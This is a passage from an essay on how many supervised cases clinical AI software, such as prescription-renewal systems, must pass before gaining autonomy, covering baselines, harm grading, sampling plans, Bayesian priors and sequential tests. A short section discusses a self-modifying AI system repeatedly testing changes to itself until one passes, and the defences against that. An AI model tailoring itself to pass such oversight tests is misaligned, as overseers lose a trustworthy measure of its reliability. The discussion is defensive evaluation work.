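If those reviewers agreed 91 percent of the time, their kappa would be only (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. The three raters above scored 0.64 on a version of kappa for several raters.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has shown a practical way to measure the human baseline. In its *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 code changes written by AI and 47 written by humans, without being told which were which. The projects had already accepted all the human changes, but the maintainers accepted only 68 percent of them. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rate by 68 percent, and still found that maintainers would reject about half of the AI changes that had passed the automated tests. The tests were too lenient, but without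 the human changes METR would also have blamed the AI for disagreement among maintainers. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so the AI's acceptance rate is out of date, but the method still applies. A hospital could use it by mixing physicians' own renewals into the reviewers' queue.

Matching the experts' agreement rate still doesn't prove that failures are rare. A reviewer might catch every bad renewal but also object to 5 percent of sound ones. If the software's true failure rate is 1 percent, that reviewer will agree with about 94 percent of its decisions. If the true rate is 3 percent, the reviewer will still agree with about 92 percent.

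A panel can settle the objections, but it should also review a random share of the decisions that the first reviewer endorsed. If only disputed cases go to a second physician, the failure count can only fall, because nobody rechecks the mistakes that the AI and the first reviewer both made. In *Real-world evaluation of an OCT-based AI decision-support system for neovascular AMD*, a study of AI triage for an eye disease, senior graders reclassified 12 discordant cases and only one concordant case, but checking only disagreements would have missed that one.

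### Cases the system hands to people

An AI that can refer cases to a person can lower its failure rate by keeping only the easy ones. Chatrath and colleagues score the whole arrangement instead:

overall success = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*

Here *c* is the share of cases the AI keeps, *a* is its success rate on those cases, and *h* is the success rate of the people who handle the rest. If software keeps 80 percent of renewals and gets 99 percent of them right, while physicians get 95 percent of the remainder right, the overall success rate is 98.2 percent. The failure rate is 1 percent on the cases the software keeps and 1.8 percent overall. The committee also cannot assume that physicians will do as well on the cases the software hands over as on their usual ones, because those may be the hardest.

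Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems on 750 clinical audit questions, such as whether an intensive-care patient had developed kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent stated its confidence, and the policy sent low-confidence answers to a clinician. On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8 percent of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5 percent. To qualify at an overall target of 76 percent, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2 percent of its answers, while Sonnet 5 needed only 29.6 percent reviewed. That target is far too low for unsupervised clinical work, but the comparison shows that systems with similar accuracy can need different amounts of review, depending on how well their confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Where nobody has measured *h*, Chatrath and colleagues recommend reporting the lowest value at which the arrangement would still qualify, so a hospital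 can check whether its own staff reach it.

A highly accurate system can still fail to recognise when a task can't be done. On one mapping benchmark that Angelidis and colleagues reanalysed, the model that did best on solvable tasks recognised only 17 percent of the unsolvable ones, while another model recognised 90 percent. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test of AI models on Australian clinical rules, proposes two requirements: a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of confident errors. Clinicians seem to want something similar. Those surveyed for *The Clinician's Veto* (2026) rejected autonomous prescribing by systems whose stated confidence is not calibrated, meaning it doesn't match how often they are right.

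The failure rate on the kept cases matters most for promotion, since nobody will check those cases afterwards. The committee still needs the overall failure rate to know whether patients are better off, and the share of needless referrals to know whether the software saves any work. All three change if the company later adjusts the confidence threshold.

### Grading failures

Suppose one system makes 20 mistakes in 1,000 renewals, each time giving a patient 60 days' supply when 90 would have been fine. Another makes four mistakes in 1,000, but one of them is renewing an anticoagulant for a patient with a bleeding ulcer. Most people would rather give the first system autonomy, even though its failure rate is 2 percent and the second's is 0.4 percent.

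Reviewers can avoid this trap by grading each failure. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* uses an adapted federal scale that runs from 0 (no potential for harm) through 3 (temporary harm) to 7 (potential for death). Grading potential harm suits a supervised phase because the reviewer stops many mistakes before they hurt anyone. In *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, radiologists graded wrong answers without knowing which ones any model had chosen, so they couldn't favour a particular system.

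The grades should also cover omissions. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions across 100 consultation cases for the harm of taking an unsuitable action or omitting a suitable one. Following an AI system's advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9 to 24.6 percent of cases, depending on the system, and omissions made up more than 80 percent of the severe errors. A renewal record that lists only wrong approvals would miss cases where a patient needed a blood test and nobody ordered it.

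Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three raters called it severe, and otherwise moved it down a grade. That reduces noise when comparing models, but in a promotion test it would favour the system. A committee could instead use the most severe grade any reviewer gives until the panel has discussed the case.

Graded failures can be weighted by severity and averaged. In *Structural error asymmetry and harm-weighted analysis of ChatGPT versus ICU Physicians*, which gave false reassurance the heaviest weight, the mean harm score on blood acid–base problems was 0.184 for ChatGPT and 0.064 for intensive-care physicians. The median was zero for both, so a minority of cases accounted for the whole difference. A weighted average works better than a plain count here, but it still lets enough good minor decisions offset a potentially fatal one. *GAPS* (2025), a benchmark for AI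 clinicians, prevents this by letting catastrophic "never events" override every other score. A promotion rule could likewise set one limit for all failures and a much lower one for grave failures.

### Setting the acceptable and unacceptable rates

Published frameworks tend to leave the numbers to the user, as both Chatrath and colleagues and Angelidis and colleagues do. The user can choose them in at least three ways, which can give very different answers. The example here, with invented figures, is software that will handle 100,000 renewals a year.

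The committee could start from the current human error rate, which is rarely zero. In *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation*, physicians' own ward-round records averaged 1.38 errors each, against 2.31 and 2.56 for two AI models. The study of eye-disease triage used routine clinicians' accuracy of 93.2 percent as the benchmark, and its AI reached 85.5 percent. Scores are hard to interpret without a human benchmark. One score in *AusClinBench* was 56 percent on the rules for authority to prescribe subsidised drugs, and nobody can call that better or worse than current practice until clinicians answer the same questions. Suppose a panel faults 2 percent of physicians' renewals. The committee might accept a 2 percent rate from the software and reject 4 percent, leaving a gap between the two because no practical test can distinguish 2 percent from 2.1 percent.

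A harm budget starts instead from the total damage that the committee will tolerate, which is the failure rate times the volume times the severity. Suppose one failure in 50 puts a patient in hospital, and the committee will tolerate at most ten such admissions a year:

100,000 × *p* × 1/50 = 10, which gives *p* = 0.5 percent.

That becomes the unacceptable rate. An acceptable rate of 0.25 percent would mean five admissions.

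To use expected costs, the committee compares the cost of review with the cost of the failures it prevents. Say a review costs $5 and catches every failure, a hospital admission costs $20,000, and any other failure costs $50. If the average failure then costs about $450, review pays for itself when the failure rate *p* is above 1.1 percent (450*p* > 5). The two rates should lie on either side of that point, far enough from it for a wrong decision to matter. Continuing review at a failure rate of 0.5 percent would waste about $275,000 a year, and promoting the system at 2 percent would lose about $400,000 a year.

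| Method | Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate |
|---|---|---|
| Current human rate | 2% | 4% |
| Harm budget | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| Expected cost | 0.5% | 2% |

Software that fails 1 percent of the time is better than acceptable by the first method, unacceptable by the second and in between by the third. The harm budget gives the oddest result, because it rules out software that would halve the 40 admissions caused by physicians with a 2 percent failure rate over the same renewals. If the volume rose to a million renewals, the limit would fall to 0.05 percent, even if the physicians the software replaced had been failing far more often. A budget makes more sense for harm that the software adds than for harm that someone else was already causing.

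Expected cost is the best starting point because it is the only one of these methods that includes the benefits lost when a system that deserves autonomy doesn't get it. But the company or insurer keeps the savings while patients suffer the failures, and few patients would accept worse service than they have now just because review is expensive. Capping failures at the human failure rate would protect patients from worse service, and a separate limit on grave failures would reduce the damage from a fault that repeats in every copy of the system.

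### Whose performance the AI should match

The 2 percent in that example was the average physician's rate, and not everyone accepts the average as the right comparison. The choice of comparison often determines whether an AI system is judged good enough. Of the 20 studies in *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, five compared AI with specialists, three with non-specialist physicians or nurses, and only two with standard care. In one study, AI detected 92 percent of cases and local radiologists detected 33 percent, though the radiologists raised fewer false alarms. In another, AI detected 95 percent of cases and the radiologist detected all of them.

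The argument for requiring AI to match the best clinician is that software can be copied, so a health system can give every patient its best software even though it can't give everyone its best doctor. Patients also seem to value higher performance. In the survey behind *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, AI as good as a general practitioner raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 19 percentage points, about as much as having a clinician present. AI better than a specialist raised it by 33 points.

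Most patients don't see the best clinician, however, and requiring an AI to match the best keeps a useful system from them. Medical boards license human doctors who meet a minimum standard, and many of those doctors are below average. Bergman's proposal that an AI should match the median candidate in the licensing examination is stricter than the rule for humans, which seems reasonable for a system that may treat far more patients than any one doctor.

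Others would compare the AI with whatever care the patient would otherwise get. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, doing nothing carried a potential for severe harm in 37 percent of cases, more than any AI system they evaluated. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. His example assumes that a physician is available there, but for someone whose prescription is about to lapse in a county without one, the alternative to the AI may be no care.

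A lower standard for underserved places risks becoming permanent. Nichol, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, asked a panel of 14 experts about AI that screens children for diabetic eye disease without a specialist. Several wanted to know how it compared with an ophthalmologist, to judge whether wider access made up for any loss of accuracy. A few thought it could be valuable even if it didn't match one. Panellists also worried that richer patients would see a person while poorer ones got only the machine. Robert Wachter expects AI-only care to become medicine's "economy class", a prediction that Emanuel and Khosla quote and reject in Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* If AI alone turns out to give the best care for a particular task, it will meet all these standards and the dispute won't matter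 for that task.

Until then, the most defensible comparison is the care patients would otherwise get, provided someone measures it. A committee could allow higher failure rates for patients who have no physician and hold the same software to the physicians' rate elsewhere. It should also set a date to revisit those higher rates, because a clinic with working software may stop trying to recruit a doctor.

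## Calculating how many cases to require

Once a committee has defined a failure and chosen the failure rate it won't accept, it can calculate how many supervised cases to require. Like the earlier bounds, these calculations assume that the cases are independent and resemble later ones. If the cases were related, the committee would need more of them.

### A record with no failures

For 20 clean cases, the upper confidence bound came from solving (1 − *p*)²⁰ = 0.05 for *p*. If the committee fixes *p* at the unacceptable rate and accepts a 5 percent chance of promoting a system that bad, it can solve the same equation for the number of clean cases, *n*:

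(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a failure rate of 5 percent this is −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, or 59 cases after rounding up.

| Failure rate to exclude | Clean cases needed | 3/*p* |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 30 |
| 5% | 59 | 60 |
| 2% | 149 | 150 |
| 1% | 299 | 300 |
| 0.5% | 598 | 600 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 |

The last column is an approximation. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *n* is about 3/*p*. Rearranged, this is the rule of three: after *n* cases without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on *p* is about 3/*n*. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) explained the rule to surgeons who were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or no complications, and recommended it for more than 30 cases. With fewer cases,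 the rule overestimates the bound, and the exact formula is easy enough to use.

Ten clean cases are a popular requirement for AI agents. After ten, the exact 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 25.9 percent. Taneja and Weber (2026) use this figure in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* to argue against promoting an agent after "ten clean approvals". Their company, Pheo, makes software that decides when an agent may act without asking, so they have an interest in stricter rules, but the arithmetic is right. They also warn against reading 25.9 percent as the chance that the eleventh case will fail.

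A short record produces a high upper bound on the failure rate, however good the system is. Drug regulators face the same problem when a side effect not seen in trials appears later. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that regulatory guidance favours the rule of three for estimating how common such an effect is, but that the estimate can be paradoxically high. If none of 300 trial patients had the reaction, the rule gives 1 percent, even if the true rate is one in 100,000.

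The 95 percent confidence level is also a convention. At 99 percent confidence, the committee would need 90 cases without a failure, instead of 59, to exclude a failure rate of 5 percent.

### Allowing some failures

Requiring a long unbroken run of successes also excludes some good systems. The 59-case rule would reject 45 percent of systems that fail only 1 percent of the time.

One unusual case can also distort a much larger test. In *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers*, Ivrissimtzis, Concannon and colleagues (2024) studied software that estimates shoppers' ages at self-checkout tills. They set the age threshold just high enough for the software to catch every minor in the test. The threshold was 26.9 years with 600 simulated minors and 25.1 with 1,500, because the smaller sample contained an outlier. They still prefer tests that allow no failures, because their tests are cheap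 to repeat and allowing some failures can hide whether the software or a test image was bad. Neither reason applies well to prescriptions, because physicians' time is expensive and a panel can examine each apparent failure before anyone counts it.

To allow up to *c* failures, the committee adds the probabilities of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to *c* failures, and looks for the smallest *n* that brings the total to 5 percent or less at the unacceptable rate. With one failure allowed, the condition is:

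(1 − *p*)ⁿ + *np*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ 0.05

At *p* = 5 percent and *n* = 93, the two terms are 0.85 and 4.15 percent, so their sum just meets the requirement. The same calculation gives the exact upper bound for a record that already contains failures. For small rates, the bound is about 4.7/*n* after one failure, 6.3/*n* after two and 7.8/*n* after three. Three failures in 250 cases therefore give a bound of about 3.1 percent, compared with 1.2 percent for no failures.

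Each of these plans keeps the chance of promoting a system with a 5 percent failure rate at or just below 5 percent:

| Cases | Failures allowed | Passes if true rate is 2% | Passes if true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 44% | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |

Nuclear engineers use equivalent numbers. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) describes Wilks' formula, which a German nuclear safety institute brought into the field in the early 1990s. Under this formula, the largest of 59 measurements serves as an upper limit for 95 percent of all possible values, with 95 percent confidence. An engineer who uses the second largest instead, because one odd reading affects it less, needs 93 measurements by the arithmetic above.

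If the committee states only that it wants to exclude a failure rate of 5 percent, nothing in that requirement favours 181 cases over 59. The shortest plan is the cheapest, so the committee will probably choose it, and will then reject almost half of the good systems without having decided to. It has to state an acceptable rate as well, and how often it is willing to turn away a system that meets it. Those four numbers (two failure rates and two chances of error) determine the smallest plan. *Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (2025), a paper on industrial sampling, works out a plan of 381 cases with a limit of 12 failures to tell 2 percent from 5 percent. The table adds other pairs, all with a risk of roughly 5 percent or less in each direction:

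| Acceptable rate | Unacceptable rate | Cases | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 61 | 2 |
| 1% | 5% | 181 | 4 |
| 2% | 5% | 381 | 12 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 523 | 5 |
| 2% | 4% | about 780 | 22 |
| 0.25% | 0.5% | about 6,280 | 22 |

The last three rows use the rates from the renewal example: expected cost, the current human rate and the harm budget. A committee that picks the harm budget needs a test about twelve times as long as one that picks expected cost. The number of cases depends on how low the rates are and how close together they are. Rates of 0.25 and 0.5 percent need eight times as many cases as 2 and 4 percent because they are eight times lower. When the rates are a factor of ten apart, 61 cases are enough.

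Some records will fall between the two rates. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing AI agents, gives these a third verdict, "inconclusive". In one example with a required pass rate of 85 percent, the confidence interval after 50 trials still extends down to 78.9 percent, so the agent neither passes nor fails. This is more honest than forcing a verdict, but the committee then has to decide what to do next. Running more cases is the obvious option, though it needs care.

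### Starting again after a failure

Suppose the rule is 59 successes in a row, and after a failure the count goes back to zero and the system tries again. This sounds strict. But a system that fails 5 percent of the time has a 4.85 percent chance of completing each attempt, so it needs about 20.6 attempts on average. Most attempts end early, and the average one lasts 19 cases. The system therefore passes after about 392 cases on average. In general, the expected number of cases is:

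(1 − *q*ⁿ) / (*p* × *q*ⁿ), where *q* = 1 − *p*

A system that fails 1 percent of the time passes after about 81 cases, and one that fails 10 percent of the time passes after about 5,000. Any system that can succeed at all eventually passes, so the restart rule only affects how long a bad system takes. A busy AI service could produce 5,000 cases within a week if it had enough reviewers.

The product that Taneja and Weber describe resets its count in this way. They report the same 392 as the number of human approvals an operator should expect to give before the agent may act alone. But they calculated it for an agent that fails 5 percent of the time, which is the kind of agent the threshold is meant to exclude. It would be better to read 392 as the average number of cases before such an agent is wrongly allowed to act alone.

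Littlewood and Wright (1997), in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*, studied this problem in the software that shuts down a nuclear reactor. The operator wanted 99 percent confidence that the software would fail on fewer than one in 1,000 demands, which takes 4,603 simulated demands without a failure. If the software failed during the test, the developers would have to repair the fault, and the regulator thought it cautious to rerun the original test without crediting earlier successes. Littlewood and Wright pointed out that this also disregards earlier failures, so even software that nobody had repaired would eventually pass.

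Their alternative counts every demand, including those before a failure. The software must reach a total of 6,635 demands if it has failed once, 8,402 if it has failed twice and 10,041 if it has failed three times. If it fails on demand 1,000, it must therefore handle 5,635 more without another failure, which is a harder test than the first. If it fails on demand 4,602, it needs only 2,033 more, because the long run before the failure still counts.

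Littlewood and Wright still count a failure after the developers have fixed the fault behind it, although one could object that the failure belongs to software that no longer exists. They assume the repair brought no improvement, since nobody can tell how much that one fault contributed to the failure rate. They admit that their model still isn't cautious enough, because a repair can introduce something worse. If an AI system's old failures are dismissed because a retrained model is new software, its old successes don't count either.

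A committee that keeps the whole record might use the plans above one after another, promoting a system at 59 cases with no failures, at 93 with one, or at 124 with two. A system that fails 5 percent of the time would then have three chances to pass, and would be promoted about 9 percent of the time. Tests designed for checking after every case avoid this problem. A committee using a fixed plan should choose one in advance and finish it.

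### Testing many systems, classes or versions

Every extra test is another chance for an unfit system to pass by luck. If a health system tests 20 unfit AI systems and each has a 5 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one is wrongly promoted is 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64 percent. Taneja and Weber acknowledge the same weakness in their design, which keeps a separate record for each combination of resource and type of action. With 100 such records at the limit, an operator should expect about five wrong promotions and has a 99.4 percent chance of at least one.

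The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent risk of error among the tests. With 20 systems, each test gets 0.25 percent, and the number of clean cases needed to exclude a 5 percent failure rate rises from 59 to 117. With 100 systems, it rises to 149. The extra protection requires relatively few additional cases, but a system with a 1 percent failure rate has only a 31 percent chance of completing 117 cases without a failure, so the committee would need a longer plan that allows some failures.

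Whether the correction is worth it depends on how many candidates are unfit. Suppose 100 systems take the 59-case test, and the good ones fail 1 percent of the time and the unfit ones 5 percent. If 20 are unfit, the committee will promote about 44 good systems and one bad one. If 80 are unfit, it will promote about 11 good ones and four bad ones, so roughly a quarter of its promotions will be mistakes.

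If software has a separate record for each class of drug and can earn autonomy in each class on its own, the chances of false promotion add up, as they do for separate systems. Requiring it to pass in every class before it gets any autonomy avoids this, but makes good software more likely to be denied autonomy. With five classes and the 124-case plan, software that fails 1 percent of the time in each class would pass all five only about half the time (0.87⁵).

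Developers can also get many attempts at a test by submitting one version of a system after another until one passes. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) addresses an automated form of this, in which an AI system keeps proposing changes to itself and testing them on the same tasks. Its method, REUSE, shares a single error budget among all the comparisons that could arise, whatever the earlier decisions are. The only feedback the system gets is whether each change was promoted, which makes it harder to tailor the next version to the test. Trying many confidence thresholds and keeping the best has a similar effect to submitting many versions, and Ivrissimtzis and colleagues warn that choosing the threshold after the test can make the software look more reliable than it is.

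Updates to a deployed system can make it gradually worse even if each one passes a test. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, call this bio-creep, a term from drug trials. In their framework, an update is acceptable if it beats the current version on at least one measure and isn't worse on any other by more than a set margin. If the margin is half a percentage point, ten acceptable updates could lower one measure by five points. Occasional false approvals add to the decline. In their simulations, bio-creep was common under simple policies that tested each update at a fixed error level. Policies that controlled errors over the whole series reduced it considerably and still approved most of the useful updates.

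### What prior evidence adds

All of these calculations start from nothing, as if nobody knew anything about the system before its first supervised case. A Bayesian calculation starts with a prior, a distribution that describes what the committee believes about the failure rate beforehand. The usual choice is a beta distribution with two parameters, *a* and *b*. It has a mean of *a*/(*a* + *b*) and carries about as much weight as having already seen *a* failures in *a* + *b* cases. After *r* failures in *n* further cases, the updated distribution is:

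Beta(*a* + *r*, *b* + *n* − *r*)

Under a Beta(1, 1) prior, every failure rate from 0 to 100 percent is equally likely. After ten cases without a failure, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 11), and the chance that the next case fails is 1/12, or 8.3 percent. People often mistake the 25.9 percent bound for this chance.

The number of clean cases needed to be 95 percent sure that the failure rate is below 5 percent depends on the prior:

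| Prior | Mean failure rate beforehand | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 50% | 58 |
| Beta(1, 39) | 2.5% | 20 |
| Beta(2, 18) | 10% | 74 |

Good prior evidence can therefore reduce the number of cases required by 38, and discouraging evidence can increase it by 16. Beta(2, 18), in the last row, requires more cases than Beta(1, 1) even though its mean failure rate is 10 percent rather than 50, because it makes a rate very close to zero unlikely. Beta(1, 1) treats such a rate as being as plausible as any other, so a clean record quickly moves belief towards it.

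The prior can easily influence the result more than the data does. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new X-ray contrast agent that had caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8 percent on the reaction rate. The old agent caused reactions in 0.15 percent of patients, and with a prior built around that figure, the bound falls to 0.11 percent. But before any patient data, that prior already gave a 95 percent probability that the rate was below 0.75 percent. If the new agent had differed from the old one in some unexpected way, the prior would have been wrong, and data from 167 patients might not have revealed the error.

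Winkler and colleagues show that the standard "noninformative" priors, which are meant to be neutral, give quite different bounds when there are no failures, some of them close to zero. In Salako and Muhammad's *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the assessor states only a few beliefs, such as how likely the failure rate is to fall in each of three ranges, and the calculation uses whichever compatible prior is least favourable to the software. For the reactor software, this raises the requirement from 4,602 failure-free demands under a uniform prior to between about 39,000 and 52,000. Much of what looks like evidence in a Bayesian calculation is therefore an assumption about the prior's shape that goes beyond the assessor's stated beliefs.

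A prior for an AI system could come from an earlier version, the same version at another hospital, or tests on old records. The committee should write down the prior and its source before the supervised period. It should also calculate how many cases the decision would require under Beta(1, 1), so that everyone can see how much the prior lowers that number.

The beta prior also gives a direct forecast of later cases, through what statisticians call the beta-binomial distribution. Starting from Beta(1, 1), after *n* clean cases, the chance that the next *m* cases are all clean is:

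(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 1 + *m*)

After 59 clean cases, the next 60 have an even chance of being clean. After 250, the length of Utah's first phase, the next 1,000 have only a 20 percent chance of being clean, with about four failures expected. A committee may find predictions like these easier to judge than a confidence bound. Littlewood and Wright prefer to state safety requirements this way for a similar reason. People who hear that a failure rate is below one in 1,000 with 99 percent confidence tend to treat one in 1,000 as the actual rate, though the bound is little help in predicting whether the system will get through a year without failing.

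### Letting the number grow with later use

The conventional 5 percent does not depend on how many cases the system will handle after promotion. Statisticians have studied the same problem for clinical trials since the 1960s, asking how many patients should try a treatment before doctors choose one for everybody else.

*Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial* (Stallard, Miller and colleagues, 2016) shows that when the population is large, the best trial size grows with the square root of the population size. In the paper's simplest example, a new treatment, whose success rate has a uniform prior, is compared with one known to work half the time. If there are 100 patients in all, it is best to try the new treatment on nine of them. The approximate formula, √*N*, gives ten.

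The square root comes from balancing two costs. Testing costs roughly the same for each case, so its total is proportional to *n*. A longer test makes a wrong decision less likely, and it also makes the remaining wrong decisions less serious, since only systems close to the break-even point are still hard to classify. Each effect shrinks with √*n*, so the expected loss per later case shrinks with *n*. For *N* cases in all, the total cost is approximately:

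*An* + *BN*/*n*, which is lowest at *n* = √(*BN*/*A*)

In the renewal example, a review cost $5 and an average failure $450, so promotion paid if the failure rate was below 1.1 percent. Suppose the committee's prior is Beta(1, 49), with a mean of 2 percent. That gives the software a 42 percent chance of deserving promotion. Each further supervised case then costs about $1.15 in savings that a good system would have brought, averaged over good and bad systems (*A*). The expected loss from a wrong decision is about $71/*n* for each later case, so *B* is 71. The best number of supervised cases is about 7.9√*N*:

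| Renewals in all | Supervised cases | Share supervised |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| 10,000 | 790 | 8% |
| 100,000 | 2,500 | 2.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 7,900 | 0.8% |

With these invented costs, Utah's requirement of 250 cases would suit software that would handle about a thousand renewals. The approximation is rough at that size, and different costs would change every row, but a fixed number can't be right for both a small pilot and a national service.

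The final decision also differs from a conventional test. The committee promotes the software if its expected failure rate, given the prior and the record, is below 1.1 percent. After 2,500 cases, that means at most 27 failures. Software exactly at the break-even point would pass about half the time. On this accounting that does no harm, because promotion and review would cost the same. Software that fails 2 percent of the time would pass less than once in a thousand attempts. Stallard and colleagues give an example in which the chance of wrongly recommending a treatment at the break-even point is 39 percent, far above the usual 5 percent. A chance that high would be hard to defend to patients if the costs left out some of the harm they suffer.

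The method can even recommend no test. In *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial*, the best trial size is zero for populations below about 3,000, and doctors should adopt the new treatment on prior belief alone. This isn't surprising, because the example assumes that the treatment is probably worthwhile and that a trial has a fixed cost of $1 million. But a company could choose its own prior and use the same reasoning to skip supervision at a small clinic. Requiring a minimum number of cases would prevent that, as would having someone other than the company set the prior.

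*N* should include only the cases that the tested version will handle. Stallard and colleagues also consider a treatment that something better may replace at any time, and they use the expected number of patients before replacement as *N*. If a developer replaces its model every 20,000 renewals on average, the best test for each version is about 1,100 cases. Over a million renewals, that is about 55,000 supervised cases, compared with 7,900 if one version handled them all, unless each version's record is good enough evidence about the next to serve as its prior.

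## Judging case by case with sequential tests and CUSUM

A committee that plans to check 181 cases and allow at most four failures will probably look at the record before case 181. If the software gets the first 100 renewals right, the reviewing physicians will ask why they are still checking. If it fails eight times in the first 40, nobody will want to carry on. Stopping early would be sensible in both situations, but the plan's error rates were calculated for a single decision at the end.

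### Looking early at a fixed plan

Using the plans for 59, 93 and 124 cases one after another raised the chance of promoting software that fails 5 percent of the time to about 9 percent. If the committee instead calculates the 95 percent upper confidence bound after every case and promotes the software as soon as the bound drops to 5 percent, the chance reaches about 12 percent by case 181. It keeps rising after that, because one lucky stretch is enough for promotion.

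Other fields have the same problem. *Bayes with No Shame* (2026) simulates a fair coin and tests for bias after 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 tosses. Each test has a nominal error rate of 5 percent, but at least one of the five finds a bias in 16.5 percent of runs. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026), an analyst who checks simulated survey data after every ten respondents, from 100 to 2,500, finds a nonexistent effect about 35 percent of the time. With unlimited data, the false positive rate can reach 100 percent, according to *Always Valid Inference* (2015), a paper on testing changes to websites.

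One remedy is to use a stricter significance level for every look at the data. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a clinical-trial example in which ten looks at the 5 percent level produce false positives nearly 20 percent of the time. Testing at 1.07 percent on each look brings the overall false positive rate back to 5 percent, but only if the researchers fix the number and timing of the looks beforehand.

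A recent rule for AI agents allows repeated attempts without any such correction. Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, divide an agent's outputs into consecutive windows and count how many outputs a person had to correct. The agent can move up a level if the correction rate is at or below a threshold and lower than it was three windows earlier. A person must approve the move, and the agent must pass a quality score if a validated one exists. An agent that doesn't qualify can try again in the next window, with no stated limit on attempts.

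Suppose each window holds 50 outputs and the threshold is 2 percent. An agent that needs correction 5 percent of the time and never improves would have about an 86 percent chance of meeting both conditions on the correction rate at least once in its first ten windows. An agent that never needs correction would never qualify, because its rate can't fall below zero. The person who approves the move might notice either problem, but the rule provides no error rate to guide them.

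### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

In *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, Wald (1945) described a test that can be applied after every case. It compares the probability of the record so far if the system had the acceptable failure rate with the probability if it had the unacceptable rate. The ratio of the two is called the likelihood ratio. The committee multiplies this ratio by one fixed number after each success and by another after each failure. Equivalently, it can keep a running score by adding the logarithms of those numbers.

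With an acceptable rate of 1 percent and an unacceptable rate of 3 percent, the numbers are:

| Result | Probability at 1% | Probability at 3% | Ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.0206 | +0.0204 |
| Failure | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.333 | −1.099 |

The score starts at zero. If α is the accepted chance of false promotion and β the accepted chance of missed promotion, Wald's approximate limits are:

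promote at ln((1 − β)/α), reject at ln(β/(1 − α))

When both errors are 5 percent, these are ln(19) = 2.944 and −2.944. At these values, every record that leads to promotion is at least 19 times as likely from a 1 percent system as from a 3 percent one. If the test promotes the 1 percent system 95 percent of the time, it can therefore promote the 3 percent system at most 95/19 = 5 percent of the time. This limit doesn't depend on how often the committee looks at the record.

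A system with no failures passes after 2.944/0.0204, or 145 cases after rounding up. Each failure costs as much as about 54 successes gain. The committee can work out the whole test in advance and then only has to count:

| Failures so far | Promote at case | Reject if the latest failure came by case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 | – |
| 1 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 254 | – |
| 3 | 309 | 20 |
| 4 | 364 | 75 |
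| 5 | 419 | 129 |

If a system's true failure rate is 1 percent, its score rises by an average of 0.99 × 0.0204 − 0.01 × 1.099 = 0.0092 per case. The score ends at the upper limit 95 percent of the time and at the lower limit 5 percent of the time, so the average final score is about 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by 0.0092 gives an average of about 290 cases. A fixed test with the same error rates needs about 520 cases and allows nine failures. A system that fails 3 percent of the time takes about 200 cases on average, or somewhat more in practice, because the last failure usually takes the score well past the lower limit. No other test with the same two error rates needs fewer cases on average at either failure rate.

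The test saves fewer cases when a system's failure rate is between the two rates. At 1.8 percent, the score has no tendency to rise or fall, and the test takes about 390 cases on average by the same approximation. Some tests will run well past 520 cases, so the committee should set a maximum in advance and not promote a system that reaches it. This can increase missed promotions but not false ones. A system that fails 2 percent of the time would pass roughly four times in ten. If the committee finds this too high, it should choose a lower unacceptable rate.

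Judging case by case also requires quick verdicts. A physician who reviews each renewal before it goes out gives one immediately. *Inspecting the quality of care* (Gomon, Sijmons and colleagues, 2023) analysed a Dutch bowel-cancer audit that counts deaths within 90 days of surgery, so a hospital can't record a success until the 90 days are over. Software judged that way could handle thousands more cases before the first verdict.

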